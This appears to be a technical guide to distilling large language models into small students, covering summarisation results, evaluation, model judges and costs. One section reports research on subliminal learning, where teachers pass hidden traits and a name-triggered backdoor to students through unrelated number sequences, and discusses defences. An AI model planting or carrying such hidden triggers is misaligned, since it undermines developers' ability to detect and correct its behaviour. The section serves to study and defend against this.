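The choice of reference summaries can reverse a ROUGE ranking. With summaries by another OpenAI model as references, GPT-3.5 scored 58.1 on ROUGE-1 and BART trained on the original data set scored 46.9. *TriSum* used the data set's own summaries as references, and there BART scored 44.0 and GPT-3.5 scored 37.4.

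Newer teachers have not changed the pattern much. Wang, Lin and Kao (*SCURank*, 2026) trained BART on summaries that nine large models wrote of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Their ranking method breaks each summary into single facts and gives more weight to facts that several models included. They tested the students against new human-written summaries of 54 articles, which avoids the poor references in the original data. The student trained with the ranking scored 44.8 on ROUGE-1, against an average of 42.0 for the nine teachers and 45.1 for Mistral-Large, one of the strongest. On BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, the teachers' average was higher (54.5 against 51.7). The ranking contributed little, since a student trained without it scored 43.8 on ROUGE-1 and did better on BLEURT (53.3).

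#### Whether the teacher's summaries are good enough

A student trained on a teacher's summaries also learns to leave out the kinds of things the teacher leaves out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five data sets that included very long documents, scientific news and texts in many languages. Crowdworkers who did not know the source of each summary ranked the human one above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

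On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues think earlier studies favoured the models partly because those studies asked for one overall preference, in which smooth writing can hide thin content. The models also kept closer to the order of the source and compressed it less.

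These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to, because the CNN/DailyMail references are highlights scraped from news sites, which are easier to beat than summaries by careful writers. An experiment with legal opinions found that training on good human summaries instead of the teacher's can work very badly.

### Key arguments in legal opinions

The most important parts of a legal opinion are the question before the court, the ruling and the reasons for it, and they can be scattered over thousands of words. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, measured how many of these arguments a summary contains. They used 1,049 Canadian opinions, averaging about 4,400 words, in which experts had marked the arguments.

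Their measure splits each marked argument into single facts, and a language model checks whether the summary states each fact correctly:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{\text{number of arguments}} \sum_{\text{arguments}} \frac{\text{facts the summary states correctly}}{\text{facts in the argument}}$$

On 87 legal summaries rated by experts, this coverage measure had a rank correlation of 0.465 with the ratings, compared with at most 0.391 for ROUGE. Coverage is still a rough substitute for an expert's opinion, and it does not account for anything a summary invents about other parts of the case.

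The teachers were GPT-5-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which had almost the same coverage (0.742 and 0.738). Each wrote summaries of about 250 words for 1,000 other opinions, using only the first 4,096 tokens of each opinion. The students were smaller Qwen3 models. The "planning prompt" column gives the results of asking an untuned student to list the arguments before writing its summary.

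| Student | Untuned | Planning prompt | Trained on experts' summaries | Trained on GPT-5-mini's | Trained on Qwen3-14B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.408 | 0.578 | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| 1.7B | 0.522 | 0.624 | 0.599 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| 4B | 0.631 | 0.679 | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| 8B | 0.658 | 0.698 | 0.526 | 0.741 | 0.781 |

With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the smallest student closed 65% of the gap and the 1.7-billion-parameter one closed 90%. The 4-billion-parameter student matched the teacher, and the largest passed it by 0.043. The smallest student's gain depends on the baseline. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering, and in this mode the untuned model scored 0.514 instead of 0.408. From that baseline, distillation closed about half the gap. For this student, the planning prompt, which needs no training, also did better than distillation from GPT-5-mini.

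Elaraby and colleagues did not test why the largest student outperformed its teacher. Training may have averaged out the teacher's errors, as described earlier for labels. If the teacher omits arguments at random, a student trained on 1,000 of its summaries can learn the usual pattern without copying each omission.

#### Omissions and errors

The table shows the percentage of the experts' facts that each student omitted and the percentage it got wrong, before and after training on Qwen3-14B's summaries. The two percentages did not rise and fall together.

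| Student | Omitted, before | Omitted, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 55.9 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| 1.7B | 43.7 | 22.4 | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| 4B | 31.8 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| 8B | 30.0 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 9.1 |

After training, the smallest student left out far fewer facts, but a lawyer reading its summaries would meet slightly more false ones, partly because it mentioned more facts. It mentioned about 44% of the facts before training and 69% after, while the share of mentioned facts it got wrong fell from 23% to 18%. For students with 1.7 billion parameters or more, training on Qwen3-14B's summaries reduced both omissions and wrong facts. With GPT-5-mini as the teacher, the rate of wrong facts began to fall only at 4 billion parameters.

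#### Ten documents, and no reasoning needed

Training on just ten of the teacher's summaries produced most of the gain. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, going beyond 100 summaries added very little. With GPT-5-mini, coverage fell between 10 and 100 summaries and partly recovered by 1,000. When the researchers repeated the small runs for two students with a different random seed, coverage changed by at most 0.031.

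Ten summaries can't teach a model much law, so the students probably had most of the necessary ability already and learned mainly which parts of an opinion belong in the summary. This would also explain why the planning prompt worked so well.

The teacher's reasoning made almost no difference. Qwen3-14B writes out its reasoning, so Elaraby and colleagues could train students on the reasoning, the summaries or both. Adding the reasoning to the summaries raised coverage by at most 0.011, and reasoning alone worked about as well as summaries alone. In mathematics, a rationale can supply steps that the answer leaves out, but a summary already shows which points the teacher chose. So a teacher with hidden reasoning is at no great disadvantage on this kind of task.

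#### Why the experts' summaries did worse

Training on the experts' summaries helped the two smallest students but lowered the others' scores. The 8-billion-parameter student's score fell from 0.658 to 0.526. Some students wrote a single sentence, in one case giving only the costs awarded to the plaintiff. Others wrote fluently about the procedural background but never reached the decision, and a few repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

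The likely cause is that the experts' text was too unfamiliar to the students. Elaraby and colleagues measured the untuned students' perplexity on each set of summaries. The median was 10 to 19 on Qwen3-14B's summaries, 14 to 29 on GPT-5-mini's and 34 to 77 on the experts'. Students did better when trained on summaries with lower perplexity, except that the smallest did better with the experts' summaries than with GPT-5-mini's. Familiarity would also explain why two equally good teachers produced unequal students, since Qwen3-14B writes more like the smaller Qwen3 models than GPT-5-mini does.

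A shared model family does not fully explain the results, since a 3-billion-parameter Llama student rose from 0.691 to 0.746 after training on Qwen3-14B's summaries and fell to 0.482 after training on the experts'. The evidence on perplexity is a correlation, and 1,000 summaries may be too few for a student to adapt to an unfamiliar style. Training on all of the collection's roughly 28,000 expert summaries could well give a different result. All the main findings come from one legal collection and one measure of coverage.

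### News summaries and short articles

The news experiment in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* compared a very small student, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, with its teacher and with alternatives that need fewer resources. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, summarised and labelled 401 news articles. The student trained only on the teacher's final answers, without the reasoning. It did badly at labelling tone but was much better at summarising.

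Three language models from different companies graded the summaries of 93 other articles on eight yes-or-no checks, and the majority decided the result of each check. Three checks concern content: whether the article supports every claim, whether the summary gives the main thesis, and whether it offers a specific takeaway. The rest concern length, tone and presentation. The table shows the percentage of summaries that passed, with the student's figures averaged over three training runs.

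| Check | Untuned | Examples in the prompt | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, averaged | 56.3 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 88.6 |
| Three or four sentences long | 69.9 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Explains a concept accessibly | 21.5 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 76.3 |
| Gives a specific takeaway | 37.6 | 36.6 | 68.5 | 89.2 |
| Makes only claims the article supports | 69.9 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 95.7 |

The student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher. It beat the same model with two or three examples in its prompt by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.2). Measured from that prompted baseline, the student closed only 27% of the remaining gap, so much of what distillation achieved was available without training. Forcing the untuned model to produce output in the required format barely helped (58.2), so the student's gain did not come only from tidier formatting.

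The average also obscures a weak result on the check for unsupported claims, where the student closed only 12% of the gap and the untuned model with examples in its prompt did almost ten points better. Distillation was much more effective at making the student sound like its teacher than at making it accurate.

#### Two other teachers

Two more teachers trained the same student from the same articles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't reason before answering, produced students that averaged 56.9, no better than the untuned model. The paper concludes that the gain depends on the teacher being a reasoning model. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the teachers' summaries also differed in quality. Llama scored only 68.8 on the same checks, and its summaries rarely gave specific takeaways. Its students gave them in 16.5% of cases, less often than before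 training. A teacher that wrote better summaries might have produced better students even without reasoning first.

The other teacher was OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, used through a commercial service that also generated extra training data. Its student scored 71.0 on summaries, lower than the reasoning teacher's student, but did better on the labels. The larger teacher did not produce a better summariser here, but the comparison is loose because the training data also differed and the service ran only once.

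#### Invented details

The student's fabrications were concentrated in short articles. Of the 93 test articles, 22 were excerpts of at most 1,200 characters:

| Summaries with only supported claims | 71 longer articles | 22 short articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 71.9% | 64.0% |
| Student of the reasoning teacher | 78.6% | 55.0% |

The student was more faithful than the untuned model on longer articles, but on short ones it added plausible details that were not in the article. In one case it invented a comparison, describing a presidency as an "Obama-style conflict". The required form may contribute to this, because the student has learned to write three or four sentences with a specific takeaway and must fill them even when the article has almost no material.

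The nine-point drop on short articles amounts to about two articles, so it could easily be chance, and the paper presents it as a direction rather than a measured effect. But the other teachers' students also differed on these articles, with Llama's students making only supported claims in 74% of cases and the commercial service's student in 36%.

The grades come entirely from language models, with no human ratings to check them against. In a test that paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, the graders marked all of them unfaithful. This shows they were not careless, but they could still miss a single invented detail in an otherwise accurate summary. When the graders saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they rated the student much less faithful than it was, because they could not find the facts it had taken from the rest.

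A simple remedy is to send short articles to a larger model. When the reasoning teacher summarised the 22 short articles and the student the other 71, the share of summaries with only supported claims rose from 73.1% to 80.7%. When Llama summarised the short ones instead, the share rose to 82.8%, but the average over all eight checks fell to 71.6 because Llama's summaries are plainer. The shop could likewise send its one-line complaints to the large model or leave them unsummarised.

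### Scientific papers and copied sentences

A scientific paper is harder to summarise than a news story, because a small change in a method or a number can make the summary false. In NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), a national-security research group at the University of Virginia trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to summarise scientific papers, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher and 1,500 papers in computer science, physics and mathematics as the source.

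Their main finding on quality is that several widely used automatic measures ranked summaries that copied text word for word above summaries that combined the paper's ideas better. A system that scores poorly on standard benchmarks may therefore write better and more readable summaries. The group recommends human review wherever the stakes are high.

Copying scores well on measures like ROUGE because a good summary of a technical paper has to reuse the paper's terms. If the reference summary mentions "sequence-level distillation with a frozen encoder", a sentence copied from the paper's introduction will probably contain most of those words in the same order, but a summary that explains the idea in plainer language will not.

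A student's training data can affect how much it copies from the source, and so how far its ROUGE score can be trusted. Wang, Lin and Kao found that training on summaries from a varied set of large models made their students more abstractive, meaning they reworded the source more and copied it less.

Scores based on a summary's content avoid part of this problem. Schuhmann, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *OSSAS (OPEN SOURCE SUMMARIES AT SCALE)*, fine-tuned models with 12 and 14 billion parameters to summarise scientific papers in a fixed format. They evaluated the models with two tests of their own, one using questions and answers and the other using ratings by a language model. The fine-tuned models performed about as well as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which were among the best commercial models of the time.

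A developer can check for copying by counting how many of a summary's four-word sequences also appear in the source, then comparing the student's count with the teacher's. If the student copies much more than the teacher, its ROUGE score will overstate its quality.

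## Testing the student before it replaces the teacher

A summarisation student can raise its ROUGE score by copying, and students trained for other tasks can also score well while doing the task badly. Before the online shop gives its messages to a student, it needs a test that exposes these failures and includes enough messages to distinguish a real loss of accuracy from chance.

### Building the test set

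People should label the test messages without seeing the teacher's answers. Shirgaonkar and colleagues trained students on the teacher's labels but measured accuracy against the data sets' original labels. The shop should test on the messages it saved when it compared pilots. If two employees label the same messages and agree on only 92% of them, the shop should revise its rules for the classes before anyone tests a model.

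The test set must also be free of near-copies of training messages. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) dropped every test prompt whose wording overlapped too much with a training example. In the restaurant-review study described earlier, Feng checked that no restaurant, review or piece of evidence appeared in both the training and test sets. For the shop, all messages about one order belong in the same set.

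A second, smaller test set should contain messages unlike the training data, such as ones about a new product line or from chat instead of email. In the spacecraft experiment, noisy sensors lowered the students' scores, a drop that the main test could not show.

Scores for each class matter as much as the average, since Feng's student gained accuracy while it stopped identifying refuted claims. Feng also counted how often the student gave a definite answer when the evidence did not justify one. Filtering the teachers' answers cut this rate by 50 percentage points, but a score for one kind of error can also mislead, because a student that never gives a definite answer would have a rate of zero.

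Small classes need extra test messages to be scored precisely. Feng's test set had 34 refuted claims, so if a student found 80% of them, the 95% margin on that score would be about 13 points either way. The shop can label additional messages about faults to score that class, and leave them out of the overall average.

### Choosing the comparisons

Shirgaonkar and colleagues tested ten setups on each language-understanding task. They ran the 405-billion-parameter teacher and two untuned students with both a plain prompt and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also trained each student separately on the teacher's answers to each prompt, leaving out the reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter student. Its distilled version was trained on the teacher's answers to the step-by-step prompt.

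| Data set | Untuned, plain prompt | Untuned, step by step | Distilled | Teacher, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.9 | 57.3 | 15.5 | 91.3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 34.0 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 92.3 |
| ANLI (pairs of sentences) | 45.0 | 54.6 | 66.8 | 82.6 |
| ConjNLI (pairs of sentences) | 54.1 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 70.0 |

The distilled student beat the untuned model on all 12 data sets when the untuned model had a plain prompt, but on only seven when it had a step-by-step prompt. On GSM8K, distillation tripled the plain-prompt score, while step-by-step prompting without distillation multiplied it by more than eleven. The distilled student answers in far fewer tokens, which may justify some loss of accuracy, but developers need to compare it with both baselines to judge that tradeoff.

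As with the pilots, each recipe needs at least three training runs. The spread between them indicates how much results may vary the next time the shop retrains its student. The shop will deploy the model from only one run, so that model needs its own test score. The shop should choose it using the messages that it used to compare the pilots, not the test set.

### How many test messages are enough

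The shop should run the student and the teacher on the same messages and, as with the pilots, count those that exactly one model gets right. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ messages, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With $d = 10\%$ and 500 messages, the margin is 2.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many messages:

| Share on which only one model is right | 500 messages | 2,000 messages | 5,000 messages |
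|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the two models were each about 85% accurate and had separate sets of 500 messages, the margin would be 4.4 points.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the student is as good as the teacher, though developers often read it that way. Suppose the student is one point behind the teacher on 500 messages with $d = 10\%$. The true difference could plausibly range from 3.8 points behind to 1.8 ahead, so a shop that will accept a loss of up to two points can't decide from this result. With 2,000 messages the range is 2.4 behind to 0.4 ahead, which still isn't enough. The shop would need a margin of error of one point, which takes about 3,840 messages.

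To compare the student with the teacher on that many messages, people need to label only the ones on which the two models choose different classes. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong. At a disagreement rate of 12%, that is about 460 labels. This measures only the difference in accuracy between the models, so the shop still needs a fully labelled set to find out how accurate either one is.

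The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. Feng's 267 test examples fell into 22 groups of related items, so the analysis resampled whole groups instead of single examples. The resulting interval for the 16.6-point gain in accuracy ran from 6.7 to 24.6 points.

### Style without ability

Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of users' questions. Crowdworkers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best student's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Scores on tests with known answers did not support these ratings. The table gives two LLaMA students' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

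| Student | Untuned | Trained on broad ChatGPT conversations | Trained on similar factual questions | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

Broad training made both students worse, while 6,000 generated questions of the right kind closed 64% of the larger student's gap.

Meanwhile the student copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method has the same layout as ChatGPT's but is completely wrong. The warning sign is ratings that rise with more training text while scores on checkable questions stay flat or fall.

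Later results have narrowed the pessimistic conclusion of Gudibande and colleagues. The students of DeepSeek-R1 learned more than style, since they could solve competition mathematics problems, although the smallest still trailed GPT-4o badly on science. This fits the paper's own finding on Natural Questions, where students improved only when the training text covered the task. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning for several model sizes. Distillation improved the mathematics results of a half-billion-parameter student by 10.4% and those of a 7-billion-parameter student by 0.2%.

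### Agreement with the teacher

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If the student's accuracy is $a$ and the teacher's is $b$, the share of messages on which they agree can range from $a + b - 1$ to $1 - |a - b|$. When both are 90% accurate, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of messages.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) directly measured how often students agreed with their teachers. They distilled image classifiers into students with the same design, which could in principle have copied their teachers perfectly. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the students chose the same class as the teacher for only 77% of the test images. Even on the training images, agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The students reached different solutions from the teacher's unless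 they started close to its final parameters. Agreement was also low in classifying film reviews. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the percentages may not carry over to pretrained language models.

As a control, the researchers also trained a second student on a different teacher by the same recipe and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed almost as much as the teacher's own student did. Much of the agreement between the original teacher and its student therefore came from both models being right, and little came from the student copying that particular teacher.

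Ramesh and colleagues tested language models on six mathematics data sets. On four, they found no reliable link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. On the other two, students that agreed more with their teachers did worse. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive link between agreement and the gains from distillation on small data sets, although agreement never reached 100%. The evidence is mixed, and agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy. The shop can still use it to work out how many messages will get a different answer when it switches models, which matters if staff have learned to work around the teacher's usual mistakes.

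### Inherited errors, broken formats and changing inputs

Agreement between the student and the teacher is harmful where the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher mislabels 80 of 1,000 test messages. The distilled student gives the same wrong label for 50 of them, and a student fine-tuned on human labels does so for 15. About 35 of the distilled student's errors then probably came from the teacher's labels. Reading the shared errors may show a pattern, such as sarcastic complaints labelled "happy". Labelling only the messages on which the student and teacher disagree saves work, but it would miss all of these errors.

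A program must be able to read the student's output. The test should count every unreadable answer as wrong and also report how many there were, because formatting problems and reasoning problems need different remedies. Two of the spacecraft students often gave unreadable answers. The test should use the prompt and length limit that the shop will use in practice, and include some awkward inputs, such as empty and very long messages. Training and test prompts easily end up different. In Feng's study, the training prompt included an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, conflicting "or stale", but the test prompt left out "or stale".

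A student that passes can still become less accurate later, as customers start writing about things that weren't in its training data. Early signs include a change in the share of messages in each class, falling confidence and more frequent disagreement with the teacher on a daily sample. These signs can also appear without a loss of accuracy, since the customers may just have different problems. The shop can check by having people label 200 random messages a month. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4 points for one month's figure and about 6 for the change between two months. A sudden collapse will show within a month, but a decline of a point a month will take much longer to detect.

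### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a failure that none of the tests above is designed to find, which they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. A teacher receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
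2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student that starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the number sequences.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl".

Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. One student named cats 87% of the time and another only 3%, and the difference came from the training method. The first was trained with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones, while the second had updated all its parameters. Many developers use LoRA because it needs less computing power.

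#### Why the two models' starting point matters

Write $\theta_0$ for the student's starting parameters and $\theta_0 + \delta$ for the teacher's, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step of size $\eta$ moves the student by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

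$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, but it covers only a single small training step and requires both models to start from the same parameters, because otherwise $J$ differs between them.

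In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal. Control students learned from numbers written by an untuned model. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

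| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually weak. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This is reassuring for teams that train a small open model on a commercial model's text. A teacher from the student's own family is also less worrying if the two differ in size, as Qwen3-14B and its students did in the legal experiment.

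#### Skills, hidden triggers and disputed results

Students can pick up traits more serious than a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a program removed any that mentioned letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at about 27%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Ordinary test messages would reveal such behaviour only if they happened to contain the trigger.

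Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with its training prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, against 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues agree that LoRA strengthens the effect, but attribute this to the limits it places on how the student can change. Other limits also strengthened the effect, as did more training data. Tang and colleagues observed transfer even when they trained all the parameters. Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA therefore seems too strong, although it depends heavily on the training set-up.

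#### What filtering can and cannot do

Removing every mention of a trait from the training data doesn't keep a student from learning it when the signal isn't in the meaning of the text. Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A language model prompted with the preference filtered out answers with even subtle hints of it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. Later checks found that some traces of the preference had survived the filter.

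The signal may be concentrated in very few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each sequence carry about 70% of the difference between what a biased and a neutral teacher would write. Leaving such tokens out of training weakens the effect, but finding them requires knowing the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that all earlier defences have this limitation.

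STIFLE looks for a hidden trait that the student may have picked up from its teacher, and nobody has to know in advance what the trait is. The teacher writes several data sets on different tasks, and a copy of the same base model trains on each. STIFLE then looks for a change in the parameters that is nearly the same in every copy, because a hidden trait should appear in all of them while useful skills vary with the task. Exaggerating that change makes the model talk about the trait, so a person can recognise it. STIFLE recovered the animal preferences it was tested on, but it always returns some change, even when there is no hidden trait, and a person has to interpret it.

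The practical defence is to choose a teacher that doesn't share the student's starting model, and to test behaviour outside the task. A good control is a student trained on the same prompts answered by a model without the suspected trait. Testing only for the teacher's known traits may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. On-policy distillation needs particular care because the student writes the training text itself, which leaves no teacher text to filter, and Tang and colleagues found that traits passed more consistently through the teacher's probabilities than through its text. The risk is small for a student that can output only four class names, but larger for one that writes to customers.

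### Language models as judges

When the student writes free text, developers often have a large model grade it, because people are slow and expensive. The Bangla experiments in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* show how much can depend on the choice of judge. Two models graded the same 1,000 summaries by a 110-million-parameter student:

| Judge | Faithfulness, out of 10 | Summaries with invented content |
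|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.64 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.82 | 25.5% |

Five of the researchers then rated 200 summaries without seeing the judges' scores, including 100 on which the judges had disagreed. Their ratings matched Claude's in 84% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 38%. On invented content, GPT-5.2 matched them only 41% of the time. Since it had flagged nothing, the researchers must have found invented content in about 59% of the summaries compared, although the sample deliberately included many disputed ones. The paper also reports the average of the two judges' rates, 12.8%, which is hard to interpret when one judge found nothing.

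A judge may also favour text from its own family of models, because it resembles what the judge would write. This matters particularly in distillation because the student imitates the teacher's style and may benefit from the same preference. Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answers to the students' slightly more than crowdworkers did. A family preference could explain this, but GPT-4 may instead have detected more of the students' errors. Using a judge from a family that includes neither the teacher nor the student avoids this possible bias.

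Agreement between model judges and people doesn't prove quality, since the students' style impressed both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers. In a test of chat answers by Shirgaonkar and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked the 405-billion-parameter teacher first of five models, but three human raters ranked it last on average. It was still fourth after excluding one rater who had scored it unusually low. The raters' favourite, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, wrote answers about 13% longer than the teacher's, and the raters may have mistaken length for helpfulness.

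#### Checking the judge

Pairing summaries with the wrong documents, as in the news experiment described earlier, is an easy first test of a judge, but only a poor judge would fail it. A harder test takes summaries that people have confirmed as correct and changes one name or number in each. The judge's sensitivity is the share of altered summaries it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of unaltered ones it flags.

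Human spot checks can then correct the judge's figure. People need to check some summaries that the judge flagged and some that it passed:

$$\text{true rate} = f \times (\text{share of flagged ones that are wrong}) + (1-f) \times (\text{share of passed ones that are wrong})$$

Here $f$ is the share of summaries that the judge flagged. Suppose it flags 25% of the shop's summaries, and people confirm 80 errors among 100 flagged summaries and find 6 among 100 that passed. The estimated error rate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.06, or 24.5%, with a margin of about 4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the summaries that passed, so extra human checks help most there. If a judge flags nothing, the whole estimate depends on the summaries that passed.

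The sample must be large enough to show which model is better, and people should check both models' output on the same inputs. Feng had people examine 20 definite answers from each of two students without knowing which student had written them. The evidence fully supported one answer from the student trained on unfiltered data and none from the student trained on filtered data. With only 20 answers each, from different inputs, the comparison could not show which student was better. But it did show that almost every answer from both contained some unsupported material, which neither student's accuracy score had revealed.

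## What distillation costs, what it saves and when it is permitted

A developer pays to build a student model upfront, then recovers the money by saving a cent or two on each item it handles. Below a certain volume, it is cheaper to keep using the teacher, even if the student is just as accurate. Training some students also requires permission from the teacher's provider, because large commercial providers restrict what customers may train on their models' answers.

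### What a developer pays up front

Generating the teacher's text is often the smallest cost of distillation. NSPDI trained its summarisers on text from Claude Opus 4.6 and estimates that summarising 100,000 technical papers with that model costs about $2,000, or $0.02 each. At that price, summaries of the 1,500 papers in its project cost about $30, and the ten summaries that gave Elaraby and colleagues most of their gain on legal opinions would cost less than a dollar. Reasoning tasks need more text. The HEAL method, for example, requires up to 60 long solutions to each hard problem. On-policy distillation saves teacher computing only for developers who can run the teacher themselves.

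Training a small student is also cheap. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) trained two summarisers, with 0.8 and 1 billion parameters, on a single L4 GPU, a modest data-centre chip, in Google's Colab service. Like many developers, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. For a table of parameters with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA of rank $r$ trains

$$r(m+n) \quad \text{numbers instead of} \quad m \times n$$

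They used rank 4. For a table of 1,024 by 1,024, that means 8,192 trainable numbers instead of about a million.

The table shows one way to spend $10,000 on a summariser like NSPDI's. Most of the money pays people to write the labelling rules, check the test set and compare the pilots. The price of the teacher's summaries comes from NSPDI, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
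|---|---|---|
| Teacher's summaries | 1,500 papers at $0.02 | $30 |
| Training | 12 runs of 5 hours on a GPU at $2 an hour | $120 |
| Human checks for the test set | 300 summaries, 15 minutes each, at $50 an hour | $3,750 |
| Other staff time | 122 hours at $50 an hour | $6,100 |

People's time makes up more than 98% of this total, so doubling the teacher text would hardly change it. Skipping the human checks would save more than a third, but the developer would be unable to tell whether the student works.

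### The break-even point

Write $F$ for the fixed cost, $c_{\text{teacher}}$ for the teacher's cost per item and $c_{\text{student}}$ for the student's. The student has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{teacher}} - c_{\text{student}}}$$

items. NSPDI doesn't give a running cost for its student, so assume $0.002 per paper. With a fixed cost of $10,000 and a teacher at $0.02, the student breaks even at 10,000/0.018, or about 556,000 papers. For a single batch of 100,000 papers, the teacher would cost $2,000 and the student $10,200.

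The break-even point depends heavily on the teacher's price. NSPDI's figure of $0.02 per paper assumes the provider's half-price rate for batches of requests that can wait. At the full rate of $0.04, the student breaks even at about 263,000 papers. If the teacher's price later halves to $0.01, it breaks even at 1.25 million. Long documents raise the teacher's cost. At the batch rate of $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.02 covers at most 8,000 input tokens, before the cost of the summary, so a developer who needs to feed in whole long papers will pay more for the teacher and break even sooner.

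Two costs are easy to leave out. One is upkeep. If monthly human checks and occasional retraining come to $300 a month, the student has to handle about 16,700 papers a month just to cover them. The other is the student's extra mistakes. If the student makes a mistake on an additional share $e$ of items, and each mistake costs $L$ to put right, the formula becomes

$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{teacher}} - c_{\text{student}} - eL}$$

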